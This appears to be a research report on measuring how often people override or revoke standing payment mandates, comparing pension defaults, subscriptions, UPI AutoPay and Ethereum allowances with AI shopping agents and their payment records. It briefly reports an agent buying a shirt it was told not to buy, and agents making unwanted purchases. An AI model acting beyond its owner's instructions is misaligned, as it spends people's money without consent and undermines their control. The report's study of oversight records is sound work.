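- She would prefer something else, but not enough to justify the effort of changing it. She accepts the arrangement at the current cost of leaving, and might not if leaving were easier.
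- She intends to change it next week, and has intended to for months. Her inaction conflicts with her own plans, so it is poor evidence of consent.
- She has forgotten about it. She might approve if she looked, but she hasn't made that judgement.
- She assumes that her employer chose 3% because it is right for her. She agrees, but partly because of advice the employer may never have meant to give.

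Many people seem to want a pension, because they join one even without automatic enrolment. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a graph of participation among workers hired before their firm introduced automatic enrolment. About 55% were participating after two months and 80% after 20 months. Vanguard's data show a similar pattern. Among employees with less than two years in the job, 90% participated in automatic plans and 39% in voluntary ones. Among those with more than ten years, the figures were 96% and 80%. However, the long-serving employees are different people from the new recruits, and may have been keener savers all along.

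Employees' preferences explain less well why they keep the default's exact terms. At Firm D, where the default was 5%, automatic enrolment initially raised average contributions, including the employer's, by 2.3% of pay. Within a year the difference had shrunk to 0.6%, even though automatically enrolled employees were still more likely to participate. Choi and colleagues infer that the default led some people to contribute less than they otherwise would have. An employee who would have chosen 8% but stays at 5% has never opted out, so she appears content in the plan's records.

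### Effort and the price of leaving

In a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane, summarised by Choi and colleagues, a modest cost of switching could produce this behaviour. The model assumes that opting in, opting out or changing the contribution rate costs the employee the equivalent of $250. In the main version, the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributes, and the employer's contributions vest gradually over two years.

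Suppose the woman would rather have her $1,200 now. She doesn't lose $1,200 by staying in the plan, because the money is still hers and her employer may add to it. If waiting for it bothers her as much as losing $150, it isn't worth spending $250 to opt out. A worker at a firm without automatic enrolment might gain only $150 by joining, so he doesn't bother either. Later, when he can expect to keep more of his employer's contributions, joining might be worth $400 to him, so he signs up.

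On this account both are acting sensibly, and her staying shows only that leaving is worth less than $250 to her. The $250 comes from a model that reproduces people's choices, not from timing employees as they filled in forms. If she could opt out in ten minutes, $250 looks high, and some of it may reflect procrastination or inattention.

Britain raised its minimum contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of qualifying earnings, the part of pay that counts towards the minimum. Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs did not rise significantly. Inertia may not be the only reason, because the employer's minimum share also rose, from 1% to 3%, which made leaving more expensive. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* gives the current split as 4% from the employee, 3% from the employer and 1% in tax relief. An employee with £20,000 of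 qualifying earnings pays in £800 and gets £1,600 in her pension, so she could have a good reason to stay even if she disliked the fund and followed it closely.

### Making people choose

Removing the default is one way to separate preference from inertia. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its 401(k), then later switched to an ordinary opt-in plan. Many more people enrolled in their first months when they had to answer, so many of those who didn't enrol in that period under the opt-in plan would have joined if asked.

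This comparison shows clearly what people choose when they can't do nothing. It is less useful for separating the effects of effort and procrastination, because a compulsory form with a deadline overcomes both. In the researchers' theoretical model, a required choice is the better policy when people procrastinate a lot and want very different contribution rates. If most people want roughly the same rate, a well-chosen default saves them the trouble of choosing.

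Reminders could help show how much inattention matters. If employees already knew when their contributions would rise, making the date more noticeable should have little effect. Choi and colleagues suspect that the employees they studied accepted fewer increases than Vanguard's because the dates were more prominent, but they couldn't test this. An employer could test it by sending a reminder to a random half of its staff.

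One way to test whether people take the default as advice is to look at colleagues who can see it but aren't subject to it. If they start copying it, inertia can't be the reason. Madrian and Shea concluded that both inertia and perceived investment advice influenced employees. Choi and colleagues ran a related test at seven firms, comparing people hired in the last six months before automatic enrolment with those hired in the six months before that. Only two firms showed any hint that the later group contributed more. This is weak evidence against an advice effect on contribution rates, and it leaves open whether people treat the default fund as a recommendation.

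Many employees under 59½ cash out their retirement savings when they leave a job, even though they usually pay a 10% tax penalty on top of income tax. But employees hired under automatic policies cashed out at about the same rate as earlier hires with similar balances, so the withdrawals don't show that automatic enrolment had trapped people who were unusually unwilling to save.

### How far the comparison with a spending mandate holds

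The household owner asked for his shopping agent, so he started out more like an employee who signed up for a pension herself. Inertia could explain why he keeps the agent, but not why he got it. His original consent is stronger evidence than an automatically enrolled employee's silence, but it may not cover an agent that behaves differently after a software update.

The owner of an AI agent also has more to keep track of than the employee does. An employee who has looked once at a 3% contribution to one fund knows roughly what will happen next month, at least until the next increase. The owner can't infer from an order of toilet paper that the agent won't buy a ten-litre drum of detergent, so the same inattention lets through a wider range of mistakes.

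Mistakes also cost an agent's owner more, relative to the sums involved, than they cost an employee with a pension. A pension contribution that an employee didn't want is still her money, and regulation limits what her employer can choose as a default. The $9 an agent spends on an unwanted air freshener is gone unless the shop accepts a return, and the agent's provider may earn a commission on the sale. But an owner who revokes the mandate loses nothing like an employer's contribution. That should make agent mandates easier to abandon than pensions, and make the benefits of staying a somewhat weaker explanation for low revocation rates.

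Switching costs apply more directly to AI spending mandates. If the agent bought the air freshener every week for the full 90 days, the owner would lose about $117. If switching cost him $250, it would make sense to let the mandate run out, even if he noticed the problem in the first week. Pressing "cancel" should cost him far less than $250, but he also has to find another agent or start doing the shopping himself. This could get harder as people get out of the habit of shopping, which Kulveit and colleagues would expect, and revocations would then fall without anyone becoming more satisfied.

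Automatic escalation is probably the closest parallel, because the terms change unless the employee objects. If an agent's provider raised the weekly cap from $60 to $70 by default, the number of owners who had kept the agent until then would be weak evidence of how many wanted the increase. The provider could find out how many did by requiring an answer before the higher cap took effect, as the company in the 401(k) study did with enrolment. But it would have to ask rarely, or owners might start approving without thinking, as many programmers seem to do with Claude Code's permission prompts.

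## How often do people cancel standing payments?

A forgotten streaming subscription resembles an AI spending mandate more than a forgotten pension does, because it lets someone else take the owner's money until the owner tells them to stop. At ten American subscription services, about 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, but about 8% left per month around the time they got a new payment card and had to enter its details to stay subscribed. Much larger records exist for bank mandates in India and token permissions on the Ethereum blockchain, but there are few published counts of how often owners revoke them.

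### What happens when a card is replaced

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large payment card network to study subscriptions to services such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. When a card expires or is lost, its replacement has a different expiry date and security code, which the subscriber usually has to give to the seller. A subscription that had been renewing automatically then ends if the subscriber does nothing.

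The researchers followed 635,021 subscriptions whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In the two months around the replacement, the share of original subscribers who remained fell by an average of eight percentage points a month, compared with two points in other months. The actual drop is probably sharper, because the data didn't show exactly when each new card came into use.

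Some people might have moved the subscription to another card instead of cancelling it. But spending on groceries and petrol soon returned almost exactly to its earlier level on the replaced cards, so people don't seem to have switched cards in general.

The jump is better evidence about attention than the ordinary cancellation rate is. Suppose a service has a steady 1,000 subscribers, with new people replacing those who cancel, and 30 subscribers lose interest each month. If everyone reviews their subscriptions monthly, those 30 cancel right away and the monthly cancellation rate is 3%.

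Now suppose each subscriber has only a 20% chance of reviewing the subscription in any month. Unwanted subscriptions build up to 150, at which point 30 people (20% of 150) cancel each month. The cancellation rate is again 3%, even though 15% of subscribers are paying for something they don't want. If new cards made everybody decide in the same month, all 150 would leave. A steady revocation rate for AI spending mandates could hide a similar backlog.

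Einav and colleagues estimated a more detailed model of this process. A subscriber's net benefit *v*, the value of the service to him minus its price, changes from month to month:

*v*ₜ = ρ*v*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ρ is how much of last month's benefit carries over, and ε is a random change. When the subscriber's card is replaced, he cancels if *v* has fallen below zero. In any other month, he makes that decision only with probability λ, and otherwise the subscription renews.

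The average estimate of λ was 0.18. At a service with that value, a subscriber would make an active decision about once every five or six months. The estimates ranged from 0.045 to 0.50, so people paid far more attention to some services than to others.

Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an estimated 87% on average compared with full attention, ranging from 14% for the least affected service to 230% for the most affected, whose subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9. Estimated attention was also lower among the 1.4% of subscribers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. An average revocation rate can therefore hide a group that needs much more protection.

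The card data don't show whether people forgot to cancel or found cancelling a nuisance. Einav and colleagues also fitted a model in which everyone is attentive, but cancelling takes effort in ordinary months and renewing takes effort after a card replacement. It fits about as well as the inattention model for half of the services and a little worse for the others, and it gives an average revenue gain of 120%. They think inattention probably matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

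Both estimates hold the original group of subscribers fixed. People who expect to forget to cancel may not sign up, and the paper cites a newspaper experiment in which fewer people subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. If sellers had to make renewal an active choice, they might gain some new customers while losing old ones.

The jump may also include subscribers who wanted to stay but never got round to entering the new card number. Their lapses are closer to expiry than to a decision to leave. About 20% of all accounts that stopped paying for at least two months started paying again during the study. Some of these subscribers had probably changed their minds, but others may never have meant to cancel.

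### American rules on easy cancellation

If the effort of cancelling keeps people subscribed, the law can reduce that effort. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required sellers to make cancelling at least as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) explains that the court objected mainly to the procedure, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, and did not decide whether the rule's requirements were justified.

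The ruling brought back a 1973 rule that covers plans such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer refuses. The rule doesn't cover ordinary automatic renewals. In March 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking with a request for public comments, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026).

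Subscribers still have some protection. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to offer a "simple" way to stop recurring charges. The Act doesn't define "simple", as Mondaq's *I’m Not Dead Yet* points out, but the FTC used it against Amazon in 2023 and Uber in 2025. More than 30 states have their own automatic renewal laws, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). New York City has also adopted click-to-cancel rules, according to Bode's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (2026).

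The FTC received at least 33 complaints a day about such arrangements in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025. The number of subscriptions probably grew as well, so the rise doesn't prove that cancelling got harder. The FTC has asked for more useful data, including how long cancellation takes by each method and how much consumers spend on services they don't use. The cancellation times would measure override latency from the owner's decision to stop, and the spending figures would give some idea of how many subscriptions people have forgotten.

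### Stopping a payment at the bank

A customer who can't get a seller to stop charging him can go to his bank. Under Regulation E, an American can stop a preauthorised transfer from his account by notifying the bank at least three business days before the payment is due. In Britain a customer can cancel a direct debit through his bank, which must also refund him if the company or the bank makes a mistake with a payment. But stopping the payment doesn't end the contract, so a gym member may still owe his fees.

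The American right to stop standing payments covers only transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals. Payments made by a household agent that orders detergent whenever the cupboard runs low are probably not covered, even though the agent's owner is in much the same position as someone with a monthly bill.

India's newer system, UPI AutoPay, lets businesses debit a customer's bank account at fixed intervals for payments such as subscriptions, insurance premiums and loan repayments. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) launched it in 2020. According to Google, the customer approves a mandate with a PIN in a payment app but doesn't need the PIN to decline it. The mandate sets limits such as the amount, frequency and duration of debits, and the merchant has to notify the customer before each one, according to Zoho's *How a UPI mandate works for recurring debits*.

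Customers can revoke a mandate in the app they used to approve it. HDFC Bank advises them to cancel two or three days before the next payment and warns that cancelling affects only future payments. If notice of a payment arrives only a day ahead, a customer who cancels immediately may still be too late to stop it.

The payment system can record who ended a mandate. NPCI tells merchants to send their own cancellations through it as requests from the payee, instead of only deleting the mandate from their records. Nearly all merchants must also let customers pause a mandate, and may not treat a pause as a reason to delete the mandate from their records. NPCI could therefore count pauses, customers' revocations and merchants' revocations separately, but its public tables for September 2024 include none of these counts.

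### Why failed debits aren't revocations

The tables in NPCI's *Ecosystem Statistics* show how many debits merchants attempted and how many succeeded. The totals below are sums across the banks in each table.

| Where NPCI counts the debits | Attempts | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' banks (50 listed) | 471 million | 120 million | 26% |
| Banks behind customers' payment apps | 129 million | 121 million | 94% |
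| Banks that collect for merchants | 121 million | 120 million | 99.9% |

The number of successful debits is almost the same in each row, but the approval rate ranges from 26% to nearly 100%, presumably because the tables differ in which failed attempts they include. Someone who looked only at the rates could conclude that Indian customers refuse either three-quarters of their standing payments or almost none.

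Most of the failures probably have nothing to do with a customer's wish to stop. NPCI classifies any failure without a technical cause as a "business decline", which includes insufficient funds and payments above a limit. The category might also include attempts to charge mandates that customers had paused or revoked, but the tables don't separate these.

The approval rate at customers' banks also fell from about 50% in January 2024 to 30% in November 2025, according to The Mainstream's *UPI Autopay wins merchant trust on scale and cost*. If every failed debit counted as an override, Indians would have overruled half of their standing payments in January 2024, three-quarters that September and 70% in late 2025. But failed debits also increase when people run out of money, so these changes are poor evidence of how closely people were watching their payments.

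Failed debits can still end a mandate. Mint reported in 2025 that they had caused customers to lose subscriptions they hadn't asked to cancel. Like expiries, these involuntary cancellations shouldn't count as revocations.

A failed payment may also make someone reconsider. Einav and colleagues cite a study by the Danish competition authority, which found that subscribers whose payments were rejected were 70% more likely to cancel. We would need to know whether customers cancelled or just never fixed the payment to separate the two effects.

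### An incomplete revocation rate for India

One published figure does concern cancellations by customers. Iyer, in *UPI Autopay Friction Persists Despite Million-User Exit Rate*, says that people cancel 30,000 mandates a day through NPCI's central website, out of roughly 100 million active ones. That gives

30,000 × 30 / 100 million = 0.9% a month

The Indian figure is lower than the 2% of original subscribers who left the American services in an ordinary month, but this doesn't show that Indians are less attentive, because the figure leaves out cancellations in payment apps and on merchants' own sites. It also comes from an investor website that warns its content may contain errors, and NPCI doesn't appear to have published it.

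The 0.9% probably misses most endings, judging by the number of new mandates. The banks listed in NPCI's tables approved about 26 million in September 2024, a pace that would produce 100 million in less than four months. If the total is roughly stable and these figures are right, about 26 million mandates must end each month, and the central website accounts for only 3% or 4% of them. The rest could be revocations made elsewhere, cancellations by merchants, expired mandates or mandates ended after repeated failed payments. These would be very different evidence about owners' control.

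Other reports suggest that many people keep paying for services they have stopped using. Indian investors now ask subscription companies how many paying customers still open the app, because some are "dead users" who have forgotten the mandate, according to Mint's *VCs look past payment figures to spot 'dead users'*. One investor reportedly withdrew from a deal after phoning a company's customers and finding that most were inactive. Some inactive customers might keep paying even if reminded, for example for a fitness app they hope to start using again. But whether customers use a service is still better evidence of consent than whether they pay for it.

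Customers have also complained about mandates they hadn't meant to create and about difficulty cancelling. *RBI asks NPCI to review UPI Autopay amid concerns over unexplained debits* (Verma and Kayastha, 2026) reports that India's central bank asked NPCI to look into the complaints. Cancelling is difficult partly because each mandate is tied to the app in which the customer approved it. A person who uses three payment apps may have to search all of them to find an old subscription.

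NPCI planned to make mandates visible and portable across apps, according to Mint's *NPCI to let users port UPI AutoPay mandates across apps* (August 2026). If revocations rise once people can see all their mandates in one place, that will be evidence that some people hadn't cancelled earlier because they had lost track of their mandates. A rise limited to people with several apps would be stronger evidence, because the change does little for people who have always used one.

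The same problem could arise with AI agents, for which NPCI is developing a payment framework and a registry. Sakhuja argues that an owner should be able to revoke an agent's authority immediately from a single place. This would make revocations easier to carry out and to count.

### Token allowances on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain on which people hold tokens, such as digital dollars, and use programs called contracts to trade or lend them. Before a contract can take tokens from someone's wallet, the owner signs an approval that names the contract and sets an allowance, the most it may withdraw. The contract can then withdraw up to that amount without another signature.

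An ordinary allowance has no end date and doesn't reset each week, unlike the spend permissions for agents described earlier. It lasts until the contract has used it up or the owner changes it. To revoke it, the owner pays a network fee to send a transaction that sets the allowance to zero.

Suppose an owner wants to exchange 100 digital dollars. If he approves only 100, the trade uses up the allowance and leaves nothing to revoke, but he must approve again and pay another fee for his next trade. Many applications therefore ask for an unlimited allowance. The trade still takes only 100, but the contract keeps permission to withdraw all the digital dollars in the wallet, including any he adds later. If a flaw lets a thief control the contract's withdrawals, the owner can lose them all.

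*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of approvals on Ethereum were unlimited. The study also examined 31 applications and wallets that people used to send approvals. Only 10% explained the risk adequately, and 16% let users change the amount. Only 0.2% of user behaviour patterns met the study's definition of good practice for limiting the risk.

That 0.2% isn't a revocation rate, and interfaces may have improved since 2022. It also doesn't measure the share of people who cared about safety, because someone whose wallet doesn't offer a smaller allowance may approve an unlimited one as the only way to make the trade. After the trade, an unused allowance costs him nothing, so he sees no monthly charge to remind him of it.

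We found no recent count of the share of allowances that owners revoke, though the transactions are public. Counting allowances set to zero would be misleading. Some tokens require owners to set an old allowance to zero before choosing a new amount, so the count would include owners who were only changing the cap. Owners also have little reason to pay a fee to remove an allowance on an abandoned wallet with no tokens in it, because it carries little immediate risk.

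A theft could provide a clearer test. Once the theft became public, researchers could take every allowance the flawed contract still held and measure how many owners revoked theirs within an hour, a day or a month. They would have to separate wallets that still contained tokens from those the thief had emptied, since owners of empty wallets might see no reason to revoke. No published measurement of this response has turned up either. Such a measurement would show how owners react to a widely known danger, but not whether they would notice a contract taking a few cents too much.

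### Reminders and forced decisions

The notice before an Indian debit and the arrival of a new American card both prompt customers to think about a payment. If they ignore the notice, the debit goes ahead, but if they do nothing after a card is replaced, the subscription usually ends. The jump in American cancellations therefore reflects both the prompt to reconsider and the reversed default. Reminders alone would probably cause fewer cancellations, especially if people received so many that they stopped reading them.

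Einav and colleagues estimated from their models that ending subscriptions every six months unless the subscriber renewed would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earn from inattention, or 48% in the model based on effort. Monthly renewal would remove all of it in either model, but satisfied subscribers would have to confirm every month that they wanted to stay. The owner of a shopping agent might accept confirming a purchase mandate twice a year, but probably not every week for a routine purchase such as toilet paper.

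People may also get fewer accidental chances to reconsider. Einav and colleagues note that some merchants may be able to update a customer's card details automatically. If an agent's card token carries over to a new card in the same way, the agent will keep buying, and its owner won't have to decide whether to keep it.

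## What records would show overrides of agent spending, and who holds them?

India's payment system can distinguish a customer's revocation from a merchant's, but the records of an AI agent's purchases are split among several companies. The agent's provider has the owner's instructions, the wallet provider and card network have the payment record, and the shop has the order. Counting overrides reliably would require matching these records, and no current system seems to do so across all the companies involved. Even perfect matching would miss bad orders that owners never noticed.

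### The smallest useful record

Nine fields would be enough to count most overrides and revocations. The table shows their values for the detergent order that the household owner cancelled.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mandate | A number that stays the same for all 90 days |
| Agent | Its provider, name and software version |
| Owner type | Household |
| Limits at the time | $60 a week, three shops, 90 days |
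| Attempted payment | $41 at 9:00, approved |
| Block or change | Order cancelled |
| Who made it | Owner |
| When he requested it | 15:00 |
| When it took effect | 15:02 |

The records also need to include purchases that nobody objects to, because these make up most of the denominator of the override rate. They need the software version because an update can change what an agent buys. They also need to show whether the owner is a household or a firm, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that human review will disappear first in firms.

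Each override record needs a field for who or what made the override, with at least six possible values: the owner, the agent, its provider, an automatic limit, a bank and a shop. Without this field, JPMorgan's blocks on agents would look like decisions by its customers. When an owner changes a spending cap, the record should include the old and new amounts.

A tenth field could show whether the owner opened the notice about the purchase. This would help distinguish owners who accepted a purchase from those who never saw the notice, although an owner can open a notice without reading it.

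### One cancelled purchase in four sets of records

Suppose the drum annoyed the owner so much that he cancelled the order and withdrew the whole mandate. His agent had paid with a card token from a wallet, so each company involved would typically hold a different part of the record.

| Company | What it can see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | His instructions and limits, the order, both requests to stop | Whether the refund arrived |
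| Wallet or card issuer | The token, the shop, the $41 charge, the refund, the token's withdrawal | What he bought and why he wanted his money back |
| Card network | The token, the shop, the amount, the agent's registration if it has one | His reasons, and any limits the network doesn't check |
| Shop | The drum, the delivery address, the cancellation | The end of the mandate, and whether he or the agent cancelled the order |

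Which records exist and who holds them depends on the payment system. Under AP2, the agent and the shop can produce the signed documents about what the agent bought. The documents about the payment can come from the agent, the credential provider, the network or the shop's payment processor. The agent must show each company only the limits that company needs to check. This is good for the owner's privacy, but it means that only the agent's provider is likely to have everything. In Visa's system, an agent can include product names, quantities and prices when it asks for card details, but it doesn't have to.

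If an owner cancels an order and revokes the mandate, the provider might log both decisions, while the wallet logs a withdrawn token, the card issuer a refund and the shop a cancelled order. Adding these up gives five stops instead of two. Somebody with only the shop's records would count the cancellation but miss the revocation.

### Why one history becomes several

The records are hard to match because each company has its own names for the same customer, agent and purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop can show an order from the customer's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge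 to that instruction.

Luitel had a similar problem in his doctoral research, which followed organisations through years of data breach records. Whenever an organisation's identifier changed or didn't match, its history split into several incomplete ones.

The same thing could happen to the household's mandate. Its agent placed 20 orders by day 58, and the owner overrode one. Suppose he got a new card after the twelfth order, and the old token didn't carry over to it. Someone who identified mandates by their tokens would see two, as if two owners had each revoked once. The first would have one override in 12 orders (8.3%) and a deleted token that looks like a revocation. The second would have no overrides in eight orders and end with the real revocation.

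Identifiers can also merge histories that should be separate. Visa lets a company called an agent enabler connect many agents to its network. These agents don't have their own token requestor ID, the number that identifies whoever asks for a card token. In each request, the enabler includes a second identifier for its relationship with the agent's provider. An analyst who used only the token requestor ID would treat all the enabler's agents as one, and the average could hide one agent's poor record.

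Luitel proposes that a "task reference" travel with every request and appear in every company's records. It would contain no name or account number. He lists five things that would have to be in place:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a way to connect the records of the whole transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

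This would settle the dispute about the shirt but wouldn't be enough to calculate a revocation rate. Luitel wants each task reference to be short-lived, because even a random number can reveal a person's activity if many companies see it for long enough. The household's 20 orders might therefore have 20 different references. The agent's provider would need to keep a list connecting those references to the mandate, and anyone checking the provider's figures would depend on that list.

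### What payment systems already record

AP2 is a published specification that companies can build into their products. Its receipts are useful for counting attempted payments. A payment receipt contains the time, a payment number and, if the payment succeeded, confirmation numbers that may help match it to a card transaction. A payment that breaks one of the owner's limits should produce an error receipt, so automatic blocks could be counted separately.

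Human overrides are much harder to find. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists only two statuses, "Success" and "Error". The payment for the drum succeeded at 9:00, so its receipt would still show "Success" after the owner cancelled the order at 15:02. The format has no field for a later cancellation or refund. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep these documents or how an investigator could retrieve them. It suggests that an automated way to request the shop's documents by transaction number would be valuable, but doesn't define one.

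Visa comes closer to recording an owner's decision. Its *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), first issued for a pilot, describes a request that cancels a customer's purchase instruction. The guide requires the request to include the method, result and time of an identity check, along with details of the device. This is fairly good evidence of who cancelled and when. But the request has no field for the reason, and it comes through the agent provider's system, so Visa would have nothing to record if the provider ignored the customer.

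Card networks can also mark payments that agents initiate. Mastercard requires agents in its Agent Pay programme to register, and says that everyone from the consumer to the shop will be able to recognise the agents' transactions. Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025) describes the programme as live and reports that the agent's identity and authorisation data are sent with the payment. In controlled transactions in Latin America, card issuers, shops and the network could all tell that an agent had started the payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic payment transactions across Latin America*.

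These flags could supply a denominator, the number of payments by registered agents. They would miss payments by an agent that types in a card number, and possibly those made with a virtual card from Stripe's Link. The flags alone also don't separate purchases under a standing mandate from purchases the owner approved individually. If 80 of 100 flagged payments had individual approval and the owners later cancelled two of the other 20, the override rate under mandates would be 10%, but dividing by all 100 flagged payments would give 2%.

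A public blockchain already shows when a Coinbase spend permission ended and which address ended it. But an address doesn't show whether its owner is a household or a firm, and one person can have several addresses. The blockchain also doesn't show when the owner decided to revoke the permission, so an analyst can't measure the delay between that decision and the transaction. If the owner cancels an order with a shop and gets a refund, the blockchain shows at most a payment from the shop to the owner.

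### A receipt for the end of a mandate

A proposed format deals directly with the difference between revocation and expiry. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Mandate Cancellation Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, would have a payment company issue a receipt whenever a standing payment authority ends. The receipt must give one of four causes:

- the payer revoked it
- the merchant ended it
- a bank, payment company or regulator ended it for a compliance reason, such as sanctions
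- it reached its agreed end date or maximum number of payments

The receipt also includes the name of the issuing company, the time it recorded the cancellation, the time the cancellation took legal effect, and a hash that identifies the mandate. The two times can differ because a cancelled direct debit may not end until the close of a working day.

Such receipts would prevent expired mandates from being counted as revoked. But they would record only the end of a mandate, so they would miss both the cancelled drum and the lower weekly cap. Also, none of the four causes would clearly fit a mandate that ended because the agent's provider went out of business.

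The two times don't fully measure override latency either. If the owner pressed "cancel" on Friday evening and the company recorded it on Monday with immediate effect, the receipt would show no delay. A third field for the time of the owner's request would capture the delay, if the company filled it in honestly.

Hopley accepts that companies could misuse the format. To avoid paying refunds, a company might label a customer's revocation as the merchant's decision, and detecting this would take outside evidence, such as a complaint from the customer. A company might also backdate a receipt, so Hopley wants anyone checking a receipt to compare its times with independent records.

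The format is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and the May 2026 version was valid only until 1 December.

### Records of terms and registries of agents

The Legal Context Protocol, which PYMNTS presents as new, focuses more on what the agent agreed to. A shopper who gives an agent $3,000 for a holiday has approved a budget, but the agent may then accept a non-refundable fare or add insurance. The protocol records the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted. It also holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

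That could help an owner prove that he never agreed to the insurance himself. It would be less useful for finding small, routine divergences, since buying a familiar $9 air freshener probably wouldn't trigger a request for approval. If the owner did refuse a request, that would also be a rejected proposal rather than an override.

According to NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions*, India's NPCI plans a national registry to identify and check agents as part of its Unified Agent Protocol. The registry would start with agents that pay through UPI and later cover cards and bills. Having one registry for all these payment methods would make it much easier to follow an agent across companies.

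NPCI would log agents' transactions but wouldn't see what they bought, according to a person familiar with the plan cited in Kawale (2026), *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*. An unwanted purchase could therefore look the same as a wanted one in its logs. The registry also isn't known to be operating. Reuters reported in early September that NPCI was expected to unveil the protocol at a Mumbai conference the following week (Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, 2026). By 11 September the protocol was on hold while NPCI worked on safeguards, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

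Microsoft, Google and Amazon have also created their own registries, and Visa has one for agents on its network. If each gives the same agent a different number, more registries will produce more mismatched records. *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International have begun work on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. This might reduce the number of mismatched records.

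All these systems would treat the three air fresheners that the household owner didn't notice as ordinary successful purchases, because he didn't cancel them.

### Market-wide records in share trading

In the United States, brokers and exchanges report orders in listed shares and options to the Consolidated Audit Trail. The reports include changes, cancellations and completed trades, and the system links them so that regulators can follow one order through several firms. A similar record of agent spending could connect an owner's instruction to the payment and any later refund.

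The American system also shows why this would be difficult. Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for it. Critics objected to gathering so much information about investors in one place, and the SEC has since let brokers leave out individual customers' names and addresses. Only regulators have access, so outside researchers can't use the data to calculate their own rates.

The European Union's approach is closer to the "agent" and "who" fields. Order records must identify the person or algorithm in a trading firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. Exchanges keep these records and give them to regulators on request, and the exchanges and their members bear the cost. Each firm chooses the codes for its own algorithms, so they are most useful to someone who can ask the firm what they mean.

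Neither system was designed to count human overrides. As in the kill-switch records, an algorithm may have cancelled an order as part of its routine operation, and a code that identifies who placed the order doesn't by itself show whether a trader later stopped it. An equivalent system for shopping agents would also have to cover far more companies, including small online shops that have never reported to a financial regulator. That expense would be hard to justify for low-value household purchases, though it might make sense for large purchases by firms.

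### Does the law require these logs?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but an agent that only does household shopping would probably not count as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but its main duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system can count as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or because its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice but not household shopping.

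A general assistant that also shops is a harder case. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless their providers explicitly exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. An assistant that most people use to buy groceries could therefore need logs because some people might use it to assess students.

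The EU AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the logs it requires are meant for tracing risks and monitoring how a system works. The Act doesn't require providers to publish how often people overrule their agents.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, is more directly relevant. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for auditable records and for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service to connect their records. NIST's early work on agent identity concentrates on agents inside organisations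 and leaves consumer agents that deal with many companies for later.

### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

A complete record of a household agent's spending would reveal what its members eat, which medicines they buy and when they are short of money. Some of this detail is unnecessary for counting overrides. Whoever counts them needs to know that the owner cancelled a $41 order, but not necessarily that it was for detergent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standard is one attempt to limit such disclosure. An executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says it lets the right companies check what a user intended without sharing too much sensitive data.

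If the record omits the product, though, an auditor who sees a cancelled $41 payment can't tell whether the agent chose something absurd or the owner found a better price. A record of why a mandate ended can also be sensitive. Hopley recommends restricting access to receipts for mandates terminated for compliance reasons, because they could reveal that a customer was on a sanctions list.

Companies have their own reasons to keep cancellation records secret. A provider's records would show competitors which products its agents choose badly, and a shop's would show which products people don't want. Providers may publish only favorable figures. They also control much of how cancellations are classified, as Anthropic did when it used its own model to sort the reasons people interrupted Claude Code. A shopping company might record a cancelled order as "customer changed requirements" when the customer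 would have called the order a mistake.

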